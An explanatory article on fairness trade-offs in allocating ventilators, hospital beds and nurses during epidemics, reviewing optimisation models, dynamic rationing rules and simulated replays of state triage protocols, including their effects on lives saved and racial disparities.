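Equal access and equal outcomes are different aims, and in this example equal outcomes saves two fewer lives. The difference grows as the groups' survival rates diverge. If the rates are *p* in A and *q* in B, where *p* is higher, equal access reduces the number of survivors from its maximum by a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(2*p*), and equal outcomes reduces it by (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*). When *q* is 0.05, these reductions are 46% and 85%. As *q* approaches 0, they approach 50% and 100%.

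Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, tightened the limits that Bertsimas and his co-authors had found on how much total benefit a fair division can lose. Their max-min rule compares the fraction of its own best outcome that each party receives. When all parties have the same best outcome, proportional fairness loses at most 6.7% of the maximum total benefit with two parties, and max-min fairness loses at most 11.1%. With 50 parties, as in a division among American states, the limits are about 74% and 92%.

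The maximum loss is higher still when the parties' best possible outcomes differ. If those outcomes are 60 and 40, as for the two groups of patients, the formulas of Cao and colleagues give a maximum loss of 16.8% for proportional fairness and 18.4% for max-min. The ventilator example loses 16.7% under proportional fairness, which is close to the maximum. The 20% loss in the table exceeds the max-min limit because that plan was chosen by comparing raw numbers of survivors. The loss can be greatest when one party could benefit greatly and many others could hardly benefit at all. With ten parties in such a case, proportional fairness can lose almost 90% of the total.

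The loss in most real problems should fall well below these ceilings. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) notes that the loss may be small when the parties' benefits follow the same random pattern, since no party then consistently benefits less than the others from the same resources. Cao and colleagues cite research on kidney exchange that found a small loss in the standard model. The ceilings are useful mainly as a warning that the loss depends on the number of parties and the spread of their prospects, both of which a planner can examine before choosing a rule.

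The price of fairness is also only as accurate as the predictions behind it, because it measures a loss of nominal efficiency. Suppose the survival rates of 0.6 and 0.4 came from a poor score and the true rate was 0.5 in both groups. Sending every ventilator to A would then save 50 people, the same as any other split, so the apparent 16.7% loss from equal access would not exist. This kind of error is a realistic worry because the SOFA score predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly. Prediction errors can also make the price of fairness look smaller than it is.

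### What theory cannot decide

Mathematics can show what each rule does and which rules contradict each other, but not which is right. For example, Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for two parties share three axioms: no waste, equal treatment of identical parties, and no effect from rescaling. For the fourth, Nash required that removing unchosen options leave the plan unchanged, while Kalai and Smorodinsky required, roughly, that a party should not lose when the options improve in its favour. Both requirements sound reasonable, and choosing between them is a judgement about fairness.

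Bertsimas and colleagues admit that the notion of a right objective can be "fairly nebulous". Cao and colleagues say it is generally understood that no single criterion suits every setting.

The planner must also choose which groups to compare. An even split between A and B can conceal a very uneven one between rich and poor patients inside each group, and dividing the same 200 people by age or by hospital would produce different plans from the same formula. The planner also has to set the weight on fairness, because the model can't determine it. In the example, a penalty of 0.11 per ventilator of gap produces equal access, but so does a penalty of 5, and neither number shows that the planner was prepared to give up ten lives. A committee can debate that figure, but it would first have to calculate it by solving the model with and without the fairness rule and comparing the totals.

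## Planning models for hospitals and regions

Several groups of researchers solved models of this kind with data from real hospitals and regions. The parties are places, such as states or hospitals, and equipment, patients or nurses move between them. The goal is usually to minimise total shortage or total deaths. Some groups solved the same model with and without a fairness rule, which shows how much the rule worsens the result.

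### Ventilators that follow the peak

At the end of March 2020, American states were bidding against one another for ventilators. Forecasts showed their epidemics peaking on different dates in April and May, so one ventilator could serve New York first and another state afterwards. Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a plan in *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing*. The plan was for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which was sending out ventilators from the national stockpile.

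In the model, FEMA can send ventilators to any state each day, and a state can send idle ones back for use elsewhere. The computer chooses the shipments that minimise the expected value of

Σ max(0, *d*ₙₜ − *y*ₙₜ), added up over every state *n* and day *t*,

where *d*ₙₜ is the number of patients who need a ventilator and *y*ₙₜ is the number of ventilators the state has for them. The total is in ventilator-days, so one patient who goes without a machine for one day counts as one. A state lends only what it holds above a floor. The floor is the part of its original stock that it refuses to share, plus a safety margin that grows with its own number of patients.

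The results depended heavily on what share of their existing ventilators hospitals had to keep for patients with other illnesses. If they kept less than 60%, FEMA's 20,000 machines nearly covered the need. If they kept more than 75%, there were shortages, which in the most extreme scenario totaled 28,500 ventilator-days, with a shortfall of 2,700 machines on the worst day. In the bad scenarios, New York needed 7,600 to 9,200 extra ventilators at its peak and could pass on 400 to 2,000 of them afterwards.

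The lending floor protects each state's own interest, but the objective doesn't consider who bears the shortage. Suppose FEMA has 100 ventilators, and two states with no machines of their own each have 100 patients who need one. Every division leaves 100 patients without a machine, so sending everything to one state scores the same as an even split, and the computer may return either. In the earlier example with groups A and B, an even split saved ten fewer lives because survival rates differed. Here an even split doesn't worsen the model's score that day, but it could over several days, because machines that one state holds below its lending floor can't be sent to the next state that peaks.

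### Moving patients instead of machines

*Optimal Resource and Demand Redistribution for Healthcare Systems Under Stress from COVID-19* (Parker, Sawczuk and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that mainly moves patients between hospitals. The model sets how many newly arrived patients each hospital sends to each other hospital within range each day. It uses the typical length of stay to calculate how many beds those patients then occupy, and it minimises overflow, the number of patients above a hospital's normal bed capacity, added up over hospitals and days.

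The model was tested on New Jersey's 75 hospitals from April 5 to June 15, 2020. Without transfers, the hospitals had an estimated 33,406 patient-days of overflow, although the state as a whole never ran out of beds. The best plan removed 88.6% of the overflow by moving 4,298 patients, or about one in seven. The largest overflow at any one hospital on a single day fell only from 244 patients to 220. A model that minimises a sum does not give priority to the worst-off hospital, though in this case the peak may have stayed high because patients already in a bed could not move.

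The plan also burdened hospitals that had been coping, filling some quiet ones to the last bed and occasionally pushing one over capacity. Parker and colleagues expected hospitals to refuse such a plan, so they added a rule that transfers may not push a hospital over capacity or make an existing overflow worse. They did not present it as a fairness rule, but it ensures that no hospital's overflow is worse than it would be without cooperation, much as bargaining theory starts from what each party would get without a deal. They combined the rule with a 5% buffer of free beds and small penalties on the number of transfers and on sudden changes in that number. Together, these changes raised total overflow only from 3,800 to 3,930 patient-days.

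These operational limits weaken the plan much more when the model distinguishes intensive-care beds from ordinary ward beds. In intensive care, the best plan without the limits removes 91.6% of the overflow, and the plan with them removes 76.3%. On the wards, the figures are 50.7% and 22.0%. The comparison applies all the limits together, so it does not isolate the effect of the rule against harming other hospitals. Still, it shows that a model with one kind of bed can make cooperation appear to involve almost no trade-off when there is one.

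Minimising overflow is of little use when every hospital is full. That was the position of New York City's 11 public hospitals, all of which exceeded their capacity in the spring of 2020. For this system Parker and colleagues tried a different objective, based on each hospital's load, meaning its patients divided by its beds:

minimise Σ | load of hospital *i* on day *t* − average load on day *t* |.

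| Plan | Highest load | Overflow (patient-days) | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 205% | 13,954 | 0 |
| Minimise overflow | 191% | 13,011 | 394 |
| Balance loads | 160% | 13,560 | 1,065 |
| Balance loads, with operational limits | 174% | 13,275 | 453 |

Full balancing leaves 549 more patient-days of overflow than the plan that minimises overflow, a difference of 4%. The larger drawback is the extra transfers. The balancing model moves patients to even out small differences, including on days when all hospitals are below capacity or all are above it. The version with operational limits avoids much of this. It requires only 59 more transfers than the overflow plan and lowers the highest load by 17 percentage points. Full balancing requires another 612 transfers and lowers the highest load by a further 14 points. A manager worried about moving sick patients would probably choose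 the limited version.

The balancing objective contains only an inequality measure, so it does not reward reducing the overall load. Average load rose slightly, from 91.2% to 93.1%, probably because the model counts a transferred patient at both hospitals on the day of the move.

All these figures describe what a central planner could have achieved if every hospital had followed the plan and the planner had known each day's arrivals. Some American hospitals refused transfers, so actual gains would have been smaller.

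### Nurses and their workload

Parker and colleagues built a second model that reassigns nurses between the New Jersey hospitals to minimise the total nurse shortage. It calculates the number of nurses each hospital needs in proportion to its number of patients, assuming each nurse works 36 hours a week. Reassignment cut the total shortage by 37.7%, from 55,119 nurse-days to 34,354.

However, the largest shortage at any one hospital rose from 145 nurses to 202. This shows the weakness of a utilitarian objective, which minimizes the total shortage. The plan took nurses from a hospital that was already short, or about to be, because this reduced shortages elsewhere by more. Adding operational penalties reduced nurse transfers from 8,851 to 1,025 with almost the same total shortage, but the largest shortage at any one hospital was still 203.

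Parker and colleagues also specified a constraint that should prevent this. On any day when a hospital is short of nurses, it must have at least as many as it started with. As long as its patients stay where they are, no hospital could then have a worse nurse shortage than it would have had without transfers. The largest shortage could therefore never exceed 145, so Parker and colleagues apparently left the rule out of the published runs.

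Even with the rule, the model would not account for how the remaining shortage affects the nurses who work through it. Suppose one hospital needs 20 nurses and has 10, another needs 100 and has 90, and ten more are available. The total shortage falls from 20 to 10 wherever they go. If all ten go to the large hospital, the small one still has half the nurses it needs, so each nurse there carries twice the normal workload. Sending eight to the small hospital and two to the large one brings them to 90% and 92% of their needs. A workload-fairness term, such as a penalty on the highest ratio of nurses needed to nurses present, would favour this second plan over the first without increasing the total shortage.

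Such a term matters because a hospital that is short of nurses usually assigns more patients to each one. A shortage in the model therefore means less care for each patient and a heavier workload for each nurse.

### Equal shares of what?

The best-known equity constraints for dividing epidemic resources between regions come from a model of Ebola. *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (Yin and Büyüktahtakın, 2021) uses data from the 2014–2015 outbreak in Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia. In the model, a planner has a fixed budget for opening and running treatment centres over eight two-week periods. The disease may spread slowly, moderately or fast in each period, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 scenarios. The model minimises the expected number of new infections and funerals.

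Without a fairness rule, some places could get nothing. In the scenario where the disease spreads fast throughout, a budget of $24 million left no money for Liberia. Yin and Büyüktahtakın therefore tried constraints of this form:

| region's share of *X* − region's share of the population | ≤ *k*.

The tolerance *k* sets how far the two shares may differ, and a smaller *k* is stricter. *X* is the expected number of infections in the infection constraint and the expected number of treatment beds in the capacity constraint. A third version, the prevalence constraint, limits the gap between a region's infections per head and the average for all regions.

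The infection and prevalence constraints hardly changed the plan. Yin and Büyüktahtakın conclude that their model balances infections between regions even without such constraints, but their own figures make that hard to accept. In the unconstrained plan, the gap between a country's share of infections and its share of the population was 42 percentage points in Guinea, 4 in Sierra Leone and 38 in Liberia. A constraint that allows gaps of about that size has no effect because the plan already satisfies it.

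Tightening the capacity constraint to *k* = 0.05, which ties beds closely to population, raised the model's total of infections and funerals by 16%, from 10,995 under a loose constraint to 12,769. Much of the money went to Guinea, where some of it would have bought beds that stood empty, while Sierra Leone had too few. Part of the increase may reflect an unfinished search, because the computer stopped after 20 hours on each constrained version without proving that it had found the best plan. The remaining optimality gaps were between 2% and 8%.

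*Design of Targeted Community-Based Resource Allocation in the Presence of Vaccine Hesitancy* (Bui, Proaño and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to COVID-19 in Arkansas. Its model covers 20 weeks from January 2021 and divides a total of 1,000 new ventilators among four regions, in weeks 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. Vaccines affect how many people fall ill, but the model does not allocate them. The uncertain quantity is vaccine hesitancy, the share of people unwilling to get the vaccine, which can develop in three ways at each stage. The model minimises expected deaths.

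They compared the most efficient plan with three kinds of rule:

- The need rule requires each region's share of critically ill hospital patients to lie within *k* of its share of the population.
- The population rule guarantees each region at least a fraction ζ of the ventilators that its population would entitle it to. At ζ = 1, the whole supply follows population. At ζ = 0.6, the planner can direct the other 40% freely.
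- The equal rule gives all four regions the same number, whatever their size.

The most efficient plan has 43,900 expected deaths. The table shows how many each rule adds or removes.

| Rule | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need, *k* = 0.001 | +50 | +464 | −16 | +55 | +553 |
| Need, *k* = 0.05 | +48 | +331 | −18 | +56 | +417 |
| Population, ζ = 0.97 | −52 | +480 | −29 | −92 | +308 |
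| Population, ζ = 0.8 | −43 | +388 | −24 | −78 | +243 |
| Population, ζ = 0.6 | −32 | +284 | −18 | −61 | +173 |
| Equal | −78 | +956 | −80 | −104 | +694 |

Region 2 contains the main cities and 57% of the population. It fares worse under every rule because the efficient plan gives it more than its share. The population and equal rules at least help the other three regions, but they cause more deaths in Region 2 than they prevent elsewhere. The equal rule prevents 262 deaths in the other regions and causes 956 in Region 2, presumably because many of the machines sent to smaller regions go unused.

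The need rule is harder to defend. It raises deaths in three regions, including Region 4, which already has the highest death rate, and saves 16 to 18 people in the remaining one. The extra deaths occur because the rule requires regions to treat similar shares of their hospital patients, but the model does not require the planner to hand out every ventilator. A planner can therefore satisfy the rule either by treating more people in one region or by treating fewer in another. Chen and Hooker found the same fault in inequality measures generally.

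The price of fairness looks small as a share of total deaths but much larger as a share of the deaths that ventilators could prevent. Bui and colleagues report that relaxing the population rule completely lowers deaths by 0.70%, and relaxing the need rule by 1.24%. However, most deaths in the model would occur regardless of how the planner divided the ventilators, and the price of fairness is normally measured as a share of the benefit that the planner can achieve. Bui and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 machines could save at most 729 patients. Measured against that ceiling, the population rule loses 42% of the achievable benefit at ζ = 0.97 and 24% at ζ = 0.6, while the equal rule loses 95%. The ceiling is only a rough estimate, but it is a better basis for comparison than total deaths.

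The level of deaths, 1.6% of the state's population in 20 weeks, is implausible. Bui and colleagues also had no record of how many ventilators Arkansas received, so they made assumptions about the deliveries. The differences between plans are therefore more informative than the totals. Starting the deliveries a month late, for example, adds about 285 deaths, nearly as many as the strictest population rule adds.

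Both studies suggest that population is a poor guide to where equipment will do the most good, which supports Emanuel and Persad's criticism of allocation by population. A limitation of both studies is that their constraints apply to averages over all scenarios, so a plan can give Liberia its fair share on average and still leave it with too little in the scenario that happens.

### Requests that arrive one after another

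Averages are a particular problem when requests come in over time, as they did at FEMA. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the agency gave priority to medical facilities that would run out within 72 hours, and a year's normal supply of protective gear was gone in weeks. Meeting each request in full is efficient in that nothing stays in the warehouse, but it leaves little for states whose epidemics start later.

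Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, worked out how well any planner can do in this position. States come forward one at a time, and the planner learns each state's demand only then. The planner sends each state one shipment, which cannot be changed later. The planner follows a max-min rule, which aims to make the lowest fill rate (the fraction of a state's demand that is met) as high as possible.

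Because future demand is uncertain, this aim can mean two things. After-the-fact (ex post) fairness takes the lowest fill rate among the states in each possible outcome, then averages over outcomes. Before-the-fact (ex ante) fairness averages each state's fill rate over outcomes, then takes the lowest average. Suppose two states each need 100 ventilators, only 100 exist, and the planner tosses a coin and sends them all to the winner. Each state's expected fill rate is 0.5, so the plan is as fair before the fact as an even split. But one state always ends up with nothing, so the plan's after-the-fact score is 0. Manshadi and colleagues give more weight to the after-the-fact measure because a pandemic happens once, and a state with no ventilators gains little from having had a chance of getting them.

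Their rule, projected proportional allocation, treats the forecast of later demand as if it were a request already on the table:

shipment = remaining supply × current demand / (current demand + expected later demand),

up to the full amount that the state needs. After each shipment the planner updates the forecast and applies the formula again.

Suppose the planner has 100 units, the first state needs 60, and the planner expects the second to need 90. The first state gets 100 × 60/150 = 40 units, a fill rate of 0.67. The second state turns out to need 100 and gets the remaining 60, a fill rate of 0.60. First come, first served would have given the first state all 60 units it needed and the second only 40, for a minimum fill rate of 0.40. If the planner had known both demands in advance, each state would have had a fill rate of 100/160, or 0.625. The rule's minimum of 0.60 is close to that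 because the forecast was only 10% too low.

It can't always come so close. Suppose a planner has 100 units, the first state needs 100, and the second will need either 100 or none, with equal probability. If the planner ships *x* units to the first state, where *x* is at least 50, the lowest fill rate is *x*/100 when the second state needs nothing and (100 − *x*)/100 when it needs 100. The average is 0.5 for every such *x* and lower if the first shipment is smaller. A planner who knew the future would average 0.75. Manshadi and colleagues compare this problem to dividing relief supplies during a hurricane that may hit the next town or veer out to sea.

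They extend the example to any number of states to find a limit that no rule can beat, and then prove that projected proportional allocation reaches it. The guarantee is a fraction of a benchmark: the fill rate that every state would get if total demand were certain to equal its average. When expected demand is well above supply, the after-the-fact guarantee for *n* states is

(*n* + 1) / (2*n*),

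which is 75% of the benchmark for two states and 51% for 50. It never falls below half. The before-the-fact guarantee does not depend on the number of states. It is 75% when expected demand equals supply and 100% when expected demand is at least twice supply. No rule can promise a fixed fraction of what perfect hindsight would achieve, because that fraction shrinks as the number of states grows.

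A small change to the rule shows why both kinds of fairness matter. The planner could refuse to give any state a higher fill rate than the lowest so far, and save the difference for later. This can only raise the after-the-fact score. But the last state to ask would always have the lowest fill rate, if it needed anything, whereas under the original rule the worst-off state varies with events. States that ask last could fairly complain that the system was biased against them from the start.

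The proportional rule requires only the expected total of later demand, and officials can explain it in a sentence. Its after-the-fact guarantee holds for a family of objectives closely related to alpha-fairness, from the plain total to max-min. Planners who disagree about α could therefore still agree on the rule, although the best plan for a particular α might do better than the guarantee.

FEMA at first used a simpler formula that gave each state a fixed percentage of its estimated need. Manshadi and colleagues show that the best such percentage guarantees as little as 41% of the benchmark, because the planner cannot adjust it as new information arrives. One advantage of a fixed percentage is that states know it beforehand. It can also give the stronger guarantee when total demand is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation below about 30% of the average.

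A test closer to the pandemic simulated an epidemic spreading along a line of four towns with 1,000 residents each. Each town's need is its peak number of infections, the peaks come about three weeks apart, and supply equals the average total need. Over 1,000 simulations, the lowest fill rate under projected proportional allocation averaged 0.782, well above the guarantee of 0.60. With perfect hindsight, it reached 0.831. The best fixed percentage was 100%, which is the same as first come, first served, and had a rate of 0.544. An earlier version of the study grouped the American states into four waves by the date of their forecast peak, and projected proportional allocation outperformed other policies by up to 33%.

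Four identical towns are a much easier setting than 50 states with different hospitals. The model also allows only one shipment per state and no new supply. Manshadi and colleagues justify these limits by arguing that a wave may last a few weeks while new ventilators take months to make. The sharing model of Mehrotra and colleagues instead assumes that ventilators can be moved elsewhere once a wave has passed. If they can, the planner has less reason to hold back supplies from the first state hit.

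A fill rate also depends on who defines demand. By March 31, 2020, FEMA had allocated 4,400 ventilators to New York. That was a fill rate of 26% measured against the 17,000 the state had ordered from manufacturers, but between 48% and 58% measured against the 7,600 to 9,200 extra machines in Mehrotra and colleagues' bad scenarios. Proportional rules reward states that overstate their needs, as earlier research on supply chains had found. Manshadi and colleagues reply that officials can verify demand in a disaster and that American law punishes false claims. Those safeguards work for patients already in hospital, but less well for a governor's forecast that is pessimistic yet sincere.

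### When the forecast is wrong

Among the studies described here, the ventilator-sharing plan depends most directly on a forecast. Mehrotra and colleagues took their demand figures from projections that the University of Washington released on March 26, 2020. Those projections assumed that every state would impose strict social distancing and maintain it until after the state's peak. Both the estimated shortage of 2,700 ventilators and its date, April 12, depend on that assumption. The earlier version of the rationing study used the university's April 1 projections.

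The regional models cover several possible futures, which their authors had to choose. Yin and Büyüktahtakın took a range for the Ebola transmission rate from earlier research. They had no data on how likely each value was, so they assumed a bell curve. Bui and colleagues varied vaccine hesitancy but held infection rates fixed, although they acknowledge that policy and new variants change those rates. In their model, planning for several levels of hesitancy instead of the average one prevented up to 87 deaths, about half the number that the mildest population rule added.

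Parker and colleagues tested their plans on past data, so their New Jersey and New York results assume that arrivals are known in advance. Because a hospital system using the model during a surge would have to predict arrivals, they also built a robust version, which plans for arrivals at the top of their likely range on a chosen number of days. In New Jersey, the robust plan left 4,173 patient-days of overflow, compared with 3,800 for the ordinary plan. In tests on 400 random sets of arrivals drawn from the likely range, both plans did better than no transfers every time, and the robust plan consistently had slightly more total overflow than the ordinary one. But in some cases the robust plan kept a receiving hospital within capacity when the ordinary plan did not.

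Manshadi and colleagues also tested their rules with inaccurate forecasts. In one test the planner overestimated demand by about 25% on average, and in another the planner underestimated it by about as much. The table gives the average of the lowest fill rate.

| Policy | Sound forecast | Demand overestimated | Demand underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected proportional allocation | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 |
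| Best fixed percentage | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.544 |
| Full optimisation | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
| Perfect hindsight | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

Overestimates of demand hurt the fixed percentage most. The target was lowered from 100% to 49% to avoid running out, which left 22% of the supply unused while towns went short. Full optimisation, which uses the whole probability distribution of future demand, did marginally better than the proportional rule when the forecast was sound. It did clearly worse when the forecast was too low, because in some simulations it shipped so much early on that the last town got almost nothing.

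The proportional rule remained effective because the planner revises the forecast after each request, so an early mistake affects only part of the supply. With few requests, the planner has less chance to correct it. In the example with 100 units and demands of 60 and 100, a forecast of 75 for the second state lowers the minimum fill rate from 0.625 to 0.56, and a forecast of 125 lowers it to 0.54. With a forecast of 40, the first state receives everything it requests, as it would under first come, first served.

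## Triage protocols replayed on patient records

Sending ventilators to the right hospital leaves open which patients there will get them. American planners wrote triage protocols for that decision, but nobody could ethically test one by withholding ventilators from patients in a trial. Researchers tested the protocols on paper instead, using the records of patients who had all received a ventilator. The method has four steps:

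1. Set the number of ventilators below the number of patients.
2. Rank the patients by the protocol, using only what doctors knew at the time.
3. Hand out the ventilators. A patient who gets one lives or dies as the record shows, and a patient who does not is counted as dead.
4. Repeat the exercise hundreds or thousands of times, because most protocols break ties by lottery, and average the results.

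Suppose seven of ten patients survived in reality and the replay allows only five ventilators. A lottery would save 3.5 people on average. If the protocol picks five patients of whom four lived, it saves four people, 0.5 more than the lottery's average.

### The rules of New York, Maryland and Colorado

New York's 2015 guidelines first exclude patients who would almost certainly die soon even with full treatment, such as some with cardiac arrest or severe burns. They then sort the remaining patients into red, yellow and blue groups by SOFA score. Maryland and Colorado convert the SOFA score into points and add more points for other serious illness, and patients with the fewest points get priority. The table gives the SOFA bands and added points used in the best-known comparison of the three protocols.

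| | New York (2015) | Maryland (2021) | Colorado (December 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First band | 7 or less | 8 or less | 5 or less |
| Second band | 8–11 | 9–11 | 6–9 |
| Third band | 12 or more | 12–14 | 10–12 |
| Fourth band | none | 15 or more | 13 or more |
| Other illness | no points | 3 points if death is likely within a year | points from an index of chronic illness that also counts age |
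| Ties | lottery | lottery | lottery |

A patient with a SOFA score of 8 is in the first band in Maryland and the second in the other two states. New York's published text does not classify a score of 7, so researchers have put it in the first band. Colorado changed its rule in 2021 to use a modified SOFA score because the kidney component seemed to put Black patients at a disadvantage.

Differences between triage protocols can determine who lives. *Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) applied six American protocols to nine invented patients who needed three ventilators between them. No two protocols produced the same result. A 57-year-old man with late-stage multiple sclerosis and a SOFA score of 2 got a ventilator under New York's rule but was excluded under a Florida hospital system's rule. A 45-year-old nurse with a score of 14 got one only under California's rule,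 because of her job.

Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, measured how often two protocols differ, which a test on nine invented patients cannot show. They applied New York's rule and the original points system of White and Lo, from Pittsburgh, to 40,439 intensive-care admissions from 2014 and 2015. New York's rule put 8.9% of admissions in the lowest priority group and the points system put 4.3% there, but only 1.6% were in the lowest group under both. Of the patients given lowest priority, 39% under New York's rule and 56% under the points system had survived to leave hospital.

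The SOFA score also depends on the timing of the readings. When Wunsch and colleagues replaced the first readings after admission with the worst from the first 24 hours, 60% of the scores changed, and 19% changed by two points or more, which is enough to move many patients into another band.

### One ventilator for every two patients

The fullest comparison of state rules is *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024), a study from Rochester, New York, of 3,707 admissions to three hospitals between April 2020 and May 2021. All the patients were adults on ventilators, about a third had COVID-19, and 72.6% survived to leave hospital. The study compared the three state rules, a lottery, a ranking by raw SOFA score, and a ranking by ten-year age bands with the youngest first.

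The computer drew 20 patients at random and paired them. In the main scenario, each pair had one ventilator, which went to the patient the protocol ranked higher. The computer repeated this until it had drawn every patient, then ran the whole exercise 1,000 times. A lottery saved 363 of every 1,000 patients. The table shows how much each rule added to that, overall and within the three largest racial and ethnic groups.

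| Rule | Lives per 1,000 patients | Life-years per 1,000 | Lives per 1,000 Black patients | Lives per 1,000 Hispanic patients | Lives per 1,000 white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Pure SOFA | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

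None of the rules comes close to what perfect foresight would achieve. Someone who always knew which patient in a pair would live could save about 100 more people per 1,000 than a lottery would. Age bands achieve less than a third of that gain, and Maryland's rule less than a tenth.

Herington and colleagues suggest that New York and Maryland did badly because they have so few priority bands. The patients' scores support this for New York. About 86% of patients had a SOFA score of 7 or less, which put them in the first band, so in three pairs out of four both patients were in the same band and a lottery decided who got the ventilator. The rule could improve on a lottery only in the remaining quarter. In 17% of pairs, a patient from the first band (76% survival) met one from the second (56%), and choosing the first patient raises the expected number of survivors by 0.10 per pair. In another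 7%, a patient from the first band met one from the third (48%), and the gain is 0.14. Over 500 pairs, these gains add up to about 13 lives, which matches the simulation.

Maryland's first band is wider still, and its penalty for serious illness may have worsened its allocations. In the Rochester data, a higher chronic illness score was associated with slightly better odds of survival after adjustment for age and SOFA. If that holds, the penalty moved some ventilators towards patients who were less likely to live. However, Herington and colleagues had to substitute diagnosis codes for Maryland's test of whether death is likely within a year, and a doctor's judgement might have been more accurate.

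The gap between the rules narrows when the shortage is milder. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, age bands saved only 5 lives per 1,000 more than a lottery, and 2.9 more than New York's rule. Herington and colleagues conclude that simplicity, openness and public acceptance may then matter more than the choice of ranking. However, much of this narrowing comes from comparing patients in pairs. Here, eight of every ten pairs get two ventilators and only two pairs have to compete for one, so each rule can achieve only about a fifth of its earlier gain. A real triage team would compare all 20 patients and refuse ventilators to the two with the worst prospects.

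Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, replayed a shortage of 30 ventilators among 244 patients in the Boston area, withholding ventilators from the patients ranked lowest in the whole group. The Massachusetts points system led to 8 extra deaths, compared with 23 under a lottery, a gain of about 61 lives per 1,000 patients in a shortage nearly as mild as Rochester's. The patients and the scoring system differed from Rochester's, but the comparison suggests that a good ranking can still be worth having when few patients must go without a ventilator.

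### Lives and life-years

Planners had argued over whether to save the most lives or the most years of life. In Rochester, the rules that saved more lives generally saved more life-years too. The two rules that took age into account ranked highest on both measures. The only difference between the two rankings was a trivial swap between the New York and Maryland rules.

Age explains most of this. Survival on a ventilator fell from 93% among patients under 25 to 50% in the oldest group, and younger patients also had more years left to live. Herington and colleagues estimated those years from national life tables by age, sex and race, then adjusted them for chronic illness. For patients under 65 they had to use the adjustment for 65-year-olds, so the totals are approximate, but the errors should be too small to account for a difference as large as that between 3,419 and 409 life-years.

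The finding applies to choosing between whole protocols, not between individual patients. It also depends on the disease killing more old people than young ones, which might not be true in a future pandemic.

### More lives, less evenly shared

Rules that saved more lives in Rochester also distributed ventilators less evenly among racial and ethnic groups. Age bands gave ventilators to 65% of Hispanic patients, 60% of Black patients and 47% of white patients, a demographic parity ratio of 72%. New York's rule gave them to between 50% and 51.1% of each group, a ratio of 98%, which is unsurprising because the rule leaves three-quarters of its decisions to a lottery.

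The white patients in the data were on average eight years older than the Black patients and eleven years older than the Hispanic patients, so any rule that favours younger patients will give white patients fewer ventilators. Multiplying each group's change in ventilators by its normal survival rate separates the effect of this shift from that of better patient selection within the group. For Black patients, extra ventilators account for about 75 of the 102 additional lives saved per 1,000, and better selection accounts for the other 27 or so. White patients lost about 24 lives per 1,000 from having fewer ventilators but gained about 28 from better selection, so slightly more of them survived than under a lottery.

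Herington and colleagues describe a preference for New York's rule in this situation as "levelling down", a philosophers' term for making people equal by holding some back without much benefit to the rest. The argument is strong against a lottery, since every group did better under age bands, but weaker against New York's rule, because some patients would have lost out. Moving from that rule to age bands would have saved about 49 more Black patients and 20 more Hispanic patients in this data set, but about 25 fewer white patients.

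Ranking patients by raw SOFA score fits the argument better. Compared with New York's rule, it saves 25 more Black patients and 34 more Hispanic patients per 1,000, and about one fewer white patient per 1,000. A planner who applied max-min to these gains would also choose this ranking, because its smallest gain, 12.4, is higher than the smallest gain under any other rule.

The study reports Maryland's results inconsistently. According to the abstract, neither Maryland's rule nor New York's produced significant racial disparities in lives or life-years saved. In the results section, this is true only of New York's rule, and only for lives saved. The tables support the results section. Maryland's rule saved 13.6 lives per 1,000 Black patients and 8.1 per 1,000 white patients, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

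The data included only 577 admissions of Black patients, so a gap of 5.5 per 1,000 amounts to about three people, and it matters little which version is right. The confidence intervals are also misleadingly narrow, because they come from rerunning the simulation on the same patients. More runs make them narrower without adding any information about other patients. They leave out, for example, the uncertainty from having only 152 admissions of Hispanic patients. The large gaps under the age-based rules deserve more confidence than the small ones under Maryland's and New York's rules.

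### Why the findings on race conflict

In *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (2021), Bhavani and colleagues had found the opposite, that Black patients were less likely to be allocated a ventilator. They used a sampling method that Herington and colleagues later extended. All the patients in the 2021 study had COVID-19, whereas two-thirds of those in Rochester did not.

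The mix of patients matters because a protocol uses only scores, and the scores differed from place to place. In Rochester, white patients had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients when they went on a ventilator, averaging 3.7 against 3.5. Among COVID-19 patients at Yale's hospitals, Tolchin and colleagues found the reverse, with first-day averages of 2.5 for white patients and 3.0 for Black patients. A rule that favours low scores would therefore have favoured different groups in the two places.

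The Boston study shows how infection rates can produce a racial gap in triage priority. Riviello and colleagues scored 498 intensive-care patients in six hospitals in April and May 2020, when the hospitals thought they might have to ration care. Of the Black patients, 15.2% were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. But 72% of the Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the white patients. The researchers found no significant racial difference in priority when they looked separately at patients with and without the disease.

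That result is uncertain because it depends on a small number of patients. The 15.2% represents 12 people, and if one of them had been in a higher group, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Splitting the patients by infection also makes the groups smaller, so a real difference would be easier to miss.

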